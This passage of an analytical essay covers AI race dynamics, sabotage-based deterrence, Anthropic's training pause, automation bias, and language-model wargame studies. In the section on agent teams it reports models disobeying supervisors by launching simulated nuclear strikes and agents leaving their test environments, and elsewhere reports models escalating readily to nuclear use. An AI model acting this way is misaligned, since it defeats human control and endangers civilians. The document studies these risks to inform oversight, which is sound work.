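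Other differences make states more dangerous than the model's teams. States can attack each other, while the teams can only adjust their precautions. A state may also contain several competing companies, and its government may not control how careful they are. Enmity in the model stops at 1, where a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, but some leaders might prefer the disaster. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

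The result about knowledge is the hardest to apply. Teams that don't know their rivals' capability still know the exact range it might fall in, so the model leaves out false alarms like the missile gap. Real governments do have such alarms, and better information can calm them. The result also covers only knowledge of capabilities, not of precautions. Teams in the model can't reassure each other by showing how careful they are, or agree to be more careful together, but states can at least attempt both.

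### Would armies race to enhance their soldiers?

In *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk*, Favaro and Schwarz (2022) ask whether states are already "scrambling to out-enhance each other", though they also urge scepticism about the hype. A government might have reason to fear sending unenhanced troops against enhanced ones. Davis and colleagues suggest that a small augmented force could defeat a much larger conventional one, and that an enemy that believed it had one might behave more aggressively. Secrecy adds to the fear, because outsiders can hardly monitor what a state does to its soldiers in a laboratory. Mantellassi and Madziwa warn that governments afraid of falling behind may abandon ethical and legal safeguards and adopt riskier neurotechnology.

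The racing model suggests this pressure should be much weaker than in AI. The gains known so far, such as keeping tired pilots alert, are too small to decide a war. A careless programme also harms mainly the state's own soldiers, whereas a disaster in the model hurts every team equally. A cautious state can therefore let its rival take the risks, then copy whatever works. Waiting looks fairly safe for most augmentations, although the British and German planners warned democracies against it.

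Many of the gains also disappear when a drug wears off or a soldier removes a headset. Davis and colleagues note that a soldier who relies on an exoskeleton may be worse off when its battery dies than one who trained to carry the load unaided. They add that drugs or gene edits with delayed side effects could later force soldiers out of service. A rival's lead may therefore partly disappear on its own. Implants and genetic changes are harder to reverse, which makes a rival's lead in them more worrying. But implants need years of trials, and a child born with edited genes would take nearly two decades to reach military age, so other states would have time to respond.

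Rivals might respond to augmented soldiers without augmenting their own. Davis and colleagues expect them to consider weapons that disable an exoskeleton's electronics, devices that jam brain–computer interfaces, or more autonomous weapons. Fear of augmented soldiers could therefore increase demand for military AI.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI that would match or surpass people at every cognitive task. It proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed.

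If the first country to build such a system could dominate all the others, a democracy would have good reason to build it first. Vinge claimed in 1993 that banning such advances only lets someone else develop them. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a comfortable lead also matters for safety, since it gives a country time to work on alignment, while a country only just ahead cannot pause without risking its lead. He added that a country with a strong lead could then negotiate international safety rules.

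The racing model gives this proposal some support, because a national project could reduce the number of teams. Merging four American companies would turn a five-team race into a two-team race. With full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, this would cut the chance of disaster from 80 to 50 per cent. But a government project might also increase the enmity. Five companies with an enmity of only 0.4 would have a 50 per cent chance of disaster, so merging four of them would not reduce the risk if it led to full enmity.

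Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not attack a project meant to dominate it and would accept the rules Washington then imposed. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to work on safety, since it has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. The original Manhattan Project is a warning, because the United States began it for fear of a German atomic bomb but continued it after American investigators had found, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near building one.

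### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect states to restrain one another by threatening sabotage, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to wreck the attempt. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares MAIM with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can win a war and so neither should start one.

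The methods range from spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on data centres. The idea is very attractive because it doesn't require trust. Large data centres are hard to hide and need a lot of power and cooling, so damaging one should be easier than defending it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states could make the stand-off more stable by agreeing which attacks count as more serious, and by building data centres far from cities.

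The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because the timing differs. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but a saboteur has to act before the rival's AI system is finished, and no sign as visible as a missile launch marks the point when a training run becomes dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz point out that private companies lead AI development and that the technology changes much faster than nuclear weapons did, so any agreed limit could soon be out of date. States might also respond to the threat of sabotage by hiding their work or spreading it across many sites.

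Rendall and colleagues question whether anyone would carry out the threat. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival to stop work that looks harmless. Most leaders may still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they might risk an attack if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. If so, MAIM would be weakest early in a rival's AI development, when sabotage is safest, and most dangerous near the end.

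### Does a race to superintelligence defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind the Commission's proposal but argues that they support the opposite conclusion. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. If so, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the project. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it kept an enormous project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves, in which case American victory would be far from certain.

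An AI system that could defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its owner if the owner lost control of it. The advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew very fast, because otherwise rivals would catch up, but the owner is most likely to lose control when abilities grow that fast. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

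They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. These are their illustrative payoffs for one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

The printed table has the 2 and the 0 reversed, but the accompanying explanation makes the intended order clear. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11 per cent) that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the state would need to think that chance was more than 50 per cent. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would do better by racing even if it were certain its rival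 would hold back.

The argument therefore depends on how bad an outcome leaders think winning would be. Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how easily restraint can fail. Suppose the United States believes that it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will build, since building carries a 10 per cent risk and holding back carries a 20 per cent risk. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would do the same, compared with 11 per cent in the earlier example.

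Katzke and Futerman's argument is convincing against anyone who expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly and overpower every army. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. But this reasoning has little force against ordinary military adoption, which promises no decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty on military AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they expect a superintelligence project to be easier to recognise because it would need exceptionally large data centres. That is less reassuring now that companies build such centres for commercial models, since the same site could serve either purpose.

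### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late 2026 one competitor tried slowing down alone. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up, and that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, in what *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as a second part to the September essay.

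The delay was for at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

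The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 per cent of its length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The figure comes from a forecasting model, so nobody can check it directly, but a small effect is plausible because other companies kept working and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

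The racing model also predicts a modest benefit when one competitor shows restraint, and a larger one if others follow. In the two-team example, suppose one team alone raises its safety level from 0.5 to 0.6. It then wins about 40 per cent of the time instead of 50, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 46 per cent. If both teams did this, the chance would fall to 40 per cent. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a section on OpenAI's wish to pace development too. But Anthropic's delay is only a rough guide to how states would behave. It was also partly in the company's own interest, because better security protects its lead.

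The estimate also raises a problem for MAIM. If a six-week delay at a leading company gains only a few days, a cyberattack causing a similar delay might achieve little more. Saboteurs would have to hit several companies, or the same one repeatedly, which would look much more like war.

Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how long it will take to make AI safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make superintelligence safe. He wants an immediate pause in AI research to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If those failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.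 If alignment needs only a few more months of work, the United States can use its lead to do that work, as Aschenbrenner proposed. But a lead of 6 to 12 months is far too short if alignment needs many years, and only an agreement with China would then provide enough time.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk, but they have not agreed to slow down. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. In September, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported, citing China's commerce ministry, that the first dialogue had taken place as part of trade talks in the United States.

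Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to call AI "super intelligence". But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, and the Chinese one still uses "AI". The White House expected the next exchange by November, and Beijing expected it in November. It is unclear whether the exchange took place.

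An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which is a danger when software can act across borders within seconds. It does not limit what either side may build. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 but did not agree on the first limits on their missiles until 1972. The former American officials whom Chow interviewed value the talks with China partly because Washington could learn about the country's progress and weaknesses. In the racing model, such knowledge can make teams less careful, but it could also correct an exaggerated fear of the other side.

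## What can go wrong when armed forces rely on these systems?

The best-documented danger is that people accept wrong advice from a machine, although military training may reduce this risk. Language models have also escalated readily in simulated crises, but the results are hard to apply because these simulations differ from real staff work. Faster links between people and machines would save very little time in a nuclear emergency and could make human approval less meaningful. None of this proves that people would do better without the machines, because people make fatal mistakes too.

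### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or miss a danger because the system raised no alarm. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice despite evidence that the system is more reliable than one's own judgement.

Relying too heavily on automated systems and wrongly rejecting their output have both contributed to deaths. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes this to an error by an automated aid and to crews' habit of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According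 to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress.

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to find out who is most likely to follow a machine's advice. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

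In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after about 20 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If they are right, a short introductory course could make soldiers trust AI more without making them better at judging it. But the experiment cannot confirm this, because it compared people with different backgrounds in AI and did not train anyone.

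Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake, because someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, only slightly more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the civilians. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

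The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing and training as for one still in development. It made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. The civilians hardly distinguished between tested advisers and those still in development. An armed force would want its officers to respond as the cadets did, since a test record is a better reason to trust an adviser than the label "AI".

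This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training made the difference. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, and may simply have tried harder. None of the cadets had yet served as an officer.

Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. However, the number of trials suggests that this figure includes cases in which the algorithm confirmed an answer that was already correct, so there was nothing to change. Algorithm aversion was probably much less common than the figure implies.

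Real targeting could produce more automation bias than this experiment did. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer may see the software's proposal first and never form an independent view. Highly accurate software can also make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer may therefore be least prepared to question a proposal after a long run of correct ones.

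### Language models in simulated crises

Over-trust would be more dangerous if the advice consistently favoured force. The first major test of this, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight countries and chose daily from 27 actions for each, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack.

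The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated at the start, even in the scenario that began without a conflict, and none later de-escalated to a statistically significant degree. Escalation sometimes jumped by more than half in a single day, in no pattern the researchers could predict.

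Nuclear attacks were rare in the four models with safety training. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one, and for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat they made up at most about 0.2 per cent of actions. But a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear escalation about 7 per cent of the time. It once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." That version was never a normal commercial product, but the gap shows that a model's restraint can depend heavily on training that a developer could change for a military customer.

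The experiment had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have been calmer. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison. The study divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them a fictional crisis between American and Chinese ships near Taiwan. Three versions of ChatGPT then simulated teams of experts in the same crisis. GPT-3.5 matched how often the human teams chose 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 matched 10 and GPT-4o matched 9, so the more capable models did not behave more like the human teams.

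The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon select targets. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, protect the ships and avoid escalation, it became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels.

In the simulated discussions, the imaginary experts rarely disagreed, even when told to debate. Describing them all as "strict pacifists" or all as "aggressive sociopaths" made no statistically significant difference to what they did. A planner who used these models to predict how a particular enemy leader would react might therefore get much the same answer for any leader.

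*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the stated intention, and both sides moved at the same time.

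At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time. The table shows how often each model crossed three thresholds.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
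|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, but GPT-5.2 never did. The game randomly made some actions more severe to imitate accidents, and this turned two of GPT-5.2's lesser attacks into all-out war. Some of Payne's footnotes wrongly present these escalations as the model's own choices.

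For anyone testing a military model, the most important result is that GPT-5.2 escalated far more under a deadline, which a safety test without time pressure would have missed. Without a deadline, its typical peak was 175 on a scale where 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is all-out war, and it lost every game against the other two models. With one, its typical peak rose to 900 and it won three-quarters of its games.

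### How well do the games represent a command post?

Payne's game rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The models received the results as they played. A real president who used a nuclear weapon would also have to consider the dead, the reaction of allies and the risk to his own cities. A model that plays a game to win may give different advice when a staff officer asks how to end a crisis.

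The roles also encouraged some of the behaviour. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", but the game had described one leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. Payne replies that the three models received the same descriptions and behaved very differently, so the descriptions cannot explain everything. His reply works well for the differences between the models, but less well for what they had in common, such as their readiness to use nuclear weapons. He also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so their effects are hard to separate.

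Simple changes to a model's instructions or settings can make it escalate much less. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they asked it to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

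Elbaum and Panter's result shows that users can influence how far a model escalates, but not that this improves its advice. The score measured only escalation, so a country that surrendered immediately could have scored very well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they could not assess whether the countries achieved their aims. If 50 extra words can make a model much more peaceful, other words could make it more aggressive, perhaps without the user noticing. For example, an officer in a real crisis would naturally mention the deadline and the consequences of defeat, which might have this effect.

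Armed forces are more likely to have a staff officer ask a language model for options than to let it launch nuclear weapons, which nobody in this debate proposes. If four of the model's five suggestions involve force, the commander will be choosing from a biased list, even though he makes the decision himself. The experiments are good evidence that armed forces should test for this bias, with deadlines and realistic orders, but they cannot show how often it would occur.

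### How much time can faster machines save?

Time pressure is most severe in a nuclear emergency. Favaro and Schwarz report that the United States can launch its land-based missiles within five minutes of the president's decision, and its submarine-based missiles within 15. The enemy knows where the land-based missiles' silos are, so a president who wants to use those missiles before an attack destroys them has to decide quickly.

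The timeline below uses their five-minute figure and approximate flight times. The five minutes each for assessment and briefing are assumptions.

| | Attack from another continent | Attack from a submarine offshore |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flight time | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Detecting and assessing the attack | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Reaching and briefing the president | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
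| Launching land-based missiles | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| **Time left to decide** | **15 minutes** | **None** |

No present brain–computer interface is faster than speech. Even if one could deliver a 60-word message instantly, it would save only the 23 seconds or so needed to read the message aloud. The president would have less than 3 per cent more time in the first case, and 23 seconds instead of none in the second. The actual gain would be smaller, because the recipient would still need time to understand the message.

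A few extra minutes could be much more valuable than a few seconds, which are too short for ground radar to check a satellite warning. Ground radar detects missiles later than satellites do and can show that the warning was false. Favaro and Schwarz also fear that leaders would use faster communication to shorten the discussion. In one of their scenarios, an AI system sends recommendations straight to the president's senior military adviser through an interface, and the other advisers are no longer needed. In another, linked launch crews act on an order so quickly that nobody has time to notice an error.

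In their third scenario, Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who overrode a false missile alarm in 1983, has a brain interface. The warning system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles and labelled its alert "high reliability". If that alert had gone directly into his and his colleagues' brains, he might have found it harder to doubt. This is speculative, since no interface can yet transmit such a message. But assurances of reliability are already hard to judge without one. The cadets in the aircraft experiments were right to give more weight to a well-tested adviser, while Petrov had to ignore that kind of assurance.

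Governments can gain far more time to decide by changing their plans than by speeding up their communications. Submarines at sea are hard to find and would probably survive a first strike, so a president prepared to lose the land-based missiles could wait to see whether any warheads landed before deciding how to respond. Critics of this approach worry that communications might not survive the attack, but strengthening them would address that danger more directly than making a briefing a few seconds shorter.

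### What does human approval add?

Armed forces often respond to concerns about AI by promising that a person will approve each strike. That person decides less if the software has already filtered the sensor data, ranked the suspects and left out some options. Even though the officer can reject the software's proposal, he can't choose a better option if it isn't shown to him.

An officer who reviews targets also needs time. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in the war with Iran. One officer reviewing them all in a 12-hour shift would have about two minutes for each. The real figure is unknown, because many officers share the work and they also review targets that nobody strikes. Two minutes may be enough to confirm that a photograph shows a missile launcher, but it is not enough to find out whether a family has moved into the building next door.

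The most important human decision may come before any target appears, when commanders choose how certain an identification must be. Israel has used a system called Lavender to search databases for suspected fighters in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think its use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept, and that early reports of officers having only seconds to check each name were probably incorrect. If so, the choice of threshold deserves as much scrutiny as the individual approvals. If the software's confidence ratings are accurate and commanders accept any name rated at 90 per cent or more, up to one in ten of those people could be misidentified, however carefully an officer checks that the rating meets the threshold.

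Kahn and colleagues argue that standing procedures can also cause errors. If a headquarters tells its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from that instruction rather than from the operator's psychology, so training operators to resist automation bias would not solve the problem.

A brain–computer interface could weaken human approval further. Favaro and Schwarz warn that an officer using one might mistake the software's recommendation for his own judgement. Requiring a separate, deliberate action, such as turning a key, would give him a chance to reconsider but use up some of the time the interface was meant to save.

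A commander could test whether approval is meaningful by inserting false targets into a training exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject. If the reviewers approve almost all of them, their approval adds very little. The exercise should also include correct proposals that look doubtful, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error but still be useless.

### What could an attacker do to a neural device?

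A device that records brain activity creates data that an enemy can steal. Favaro and Schwarz ask whether soldiers who use the same technology as civilians might reveal sensitive information. Fitness trackers have already done this. In January 2018, analysts noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the Strava app showed the outlines of military bases in countries such as Syria and Afghanistan. Neural devices are also spreading through consumer markets, and Mantellassi and Madziwa describe headbands that monitor concentration and stress, as well as augmented-reality glasses, launched by Meta in 2025, that are controlled through a neural interface. Fatigue records from a whole unit might show an enemy when the unit's sentries are least alert, though one soldier's record would be of limited use.

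False signals could do more immediate damage. An attacker who altered the data from a fatigue monitor might make an exhausted pilot appear fit to fly, or cause a squadron of rested pilots to be grounded. An attacker who gained control of a brain-operated drone could send it commands that its operator never intended. If the device also stimulated the nervous system, the attacker might change the user's alertness or cause pain, depending on where the electrodes were and how much current the hardware allowed.

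These attacks are plausible because similar weaknesses have appeared in medical implants. In 2017 American regulators approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers after researchers found that someone nearby could tamper with their settings. Regulators knew of no patients harmed by such an attack. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which suggests that fixing a unit's implants during a war would be difficult.

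An enemy who can jam a device may not need to break into it. A soldier whose headset fails can go back to a radio and keyboard if he has kept practising with them. An implant that stops working may also do little harm, but one that regulates mood or wakefulness could leave its user worse off than before. Armed forces have fielded almost none of these devices, so they still have time to require local data storage, a manual off switch and strict limits on electrical current.

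### When AI agents work in teams

The risks described so far would exist even if the software did what its users intended. But alignment is imperfect, and in its January 2026 memorandum the Pentagon accepted that as a lesser risk than moving too slowly. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments by Xu and colleagues (2025) with 12 models in simulated settings, where models disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. Better reasoning did not solve the problem. These were also simulations, but disobedience is a different failure from escalation, because a model that ignores a good order is not under its commander's control. AI companies have also disclosed that agents left their test environments.

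Armed forces plan to use several AI agents together. People in a group often do less than they would alone because each expects someone else to act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A team of AI agents could fail in a similar way if each relied on the others to check for errors.

Extra checks can lose their benefit when each agent relies on the others to catch errors. To take invented numbers, a single agent told that nobody else will check might catch 70 per cent of dangerous errors. Four agents that each caught 50 per cent independently would together catch about 94 per cent. But if each relied on the others and caught only 20 per cent, the four would together catch about 59 per cent, fewer than the single agent. They would catch even fewer if they all used the same model and had the same blind spots.

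In battle management, one agent might gather intelligence, a second propose targets, a third look for nearby civilians and a fourth assign aircraft. The second might propose a building without checking that the first had confirmed its use, and the fourth might assign aircraft without checking that the third had used the latest images. The officer at the end might then add to this over-trust by approving the strike because four agents had apparently checked it.

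The Pentagon could plant errors in an exercise and test whether a team of agents catches more of them than a single agent does. It could also try teams built from different models. In the Taiwan game, a single model playing a whole team of experts produced little disagreement, so copies of one model may not check one another well.

### Would people do better without the machines?

Supporters of military AI can reasonably reply that tired and frightened people make terrible mistakes too. The crew of the Vincennes would have saved 290 lives by relying on the ship's computer. Favaro and Schwarz are mostly worried about augmentation, but they note that missile crews on long alerts have reported hallucinations, poor balance and lapses of attention. They suggest that sensors could show when a crew member needs a break, which might prevent an accidental nuclear launch. People can also trust other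 people too much. In the nine-country experiment, a well-trained human analyst changed more minds than an equally well-trained algorithm, although half of the analyst's advice was wrong.

Better information could also spare civilians. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military office. Databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. Software might have detected the discrepancy by comparing many sources. If it had used only the outdated databases, it would have made the same mistake faster, and perhaps reassured planners with a high confidence score.

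Single cases cannot settle the question, because the machine was right on the Vincennes and wrong in Petrov's bunker. The existing experiments don't settle it either, since the aircraft test had correct answers but used cadets and civilians. The simulated Taiwan crisis involved experts, but their decisions couldn't be scored because the scenario had no correct answers.

A useful trial would give the same realistic targeting problems to two groups of serving officers, one with the software and one without. Some officers in each group should be short of sleep, and all should work to realistic deadlines. The organisers would know which targets were genuine and would include misleading data and software errors. They could then count the civilians each group would have hit and the real threats it would have missed. A third group with better maps and longer shifts for checking, but no AI, would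 show whether simpler improvements could work as well.

Armed forces would also need to check real strikes, ideally by having independent investigators examine a random sample. They should report total harm as well as the error rate, because faster targeting can increase the number of attacks. Suppose a force without AI strikes 100 targets, and 4 per cent of the strikes are mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but lets the force strike 300 targets, mistaken strikes rise from four to six. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the extra 200 strikes shortened the war or the force simply worked through a longer list of targets.

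## Who controls a transformative system once the state depends on it?

The US government has more power over its AI suppliers than they have over it, but it cannot replace them quickly. In 2026 it shut Anthropic out of military work for refusing to drop two limits on how its Claude models could be used, and it used export controls to force two of the company's models off the market. Replacing Claude in the Pentagon's classified systems still took more than six months. A few officials or executives could also turn such systems against their own country. Seizing power by force has always required many people to cooperate, and capable machines could reduce that need.

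### The quarrel over two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026) gives the fullest account of their dispute with its maker, Anthropic. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its contract limits and permit "all lawful uses", a demand that Hegseth extended to every AI contract in January 2026. Anthropic, which already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, gave up most of its limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

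Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can lawfully buy location records from data brokers. An analyst might need days to reconstruct one person's movements from these records, but a model could do it for millions of people. The company also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare because it did not believe Claude could yet fight unsupervised without making grave mistakes.

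The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who decides how the military uses Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold "any veto power" over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception. He also objected to an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took this as a sign that the company might cut off its software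 in the middle of a fight. Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

The Pentagon was right to reject the absurd idea of having to telephone a supplier during an attack. But a clear ban written in advance would not require such a call, and a ban on things the Pentagon doesn't want to do should restrict it little. The banned uses are hard to define, though. Warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, and a commander could reasonably worry that a company's lawyers would one day call something similar "autonomous warfare".

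On 24 February Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Amodei three days to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government make companies fill defence orders. The threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

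The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even unrelated work. His formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

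### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotaging a system, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise "subverting" it | Sabotaging a system, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulating" it |
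| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
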